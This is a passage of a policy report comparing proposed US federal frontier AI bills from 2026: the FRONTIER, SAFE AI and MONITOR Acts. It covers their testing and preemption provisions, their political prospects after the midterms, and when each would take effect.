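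*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) explains that OpenAI proposed a similar bargain that week, which would copy the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states. A single rule is simpler for developers, and Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic supporter, preferred uniform standards to a patchwork of state ones. But Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding the states a "non-starter". Congress also moves slowly, and a weak federal law that blocked stronger state ones could leave the public less protected.

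Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the state's part in release decisions when they turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act in July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July bill, describes duties that grow with a developer's size. Any developer whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train would have to report incidents. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a plan and undergo a yearly audit. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write the main rules.

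By 4 December Trahan had revised the bill, but Obernolte had not formally backed it. Two other proposals competed with it. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests | Government staff inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
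| Before release | Model must meet government standards | Developer needs approval | No binding federal safety standards |

All three would let the government block a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, as it would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, which the voluntary review does not cover. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, argued in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that developers should "show they've done their homework" before wide use. The outline also promises due process for the companies.

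Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both houses. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged strong legislation much more likely than before. Such legislation would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. In November Trump told foreign leaders that his administration opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

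Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would start 18 months later. If the bill became law in March 2027, most of the new system would not exist until about September 2028. Congress could avoid repeating what happened in June 2026 by making the duty to give reasons and the right to a quick appeal start on the same day as the power to halt.
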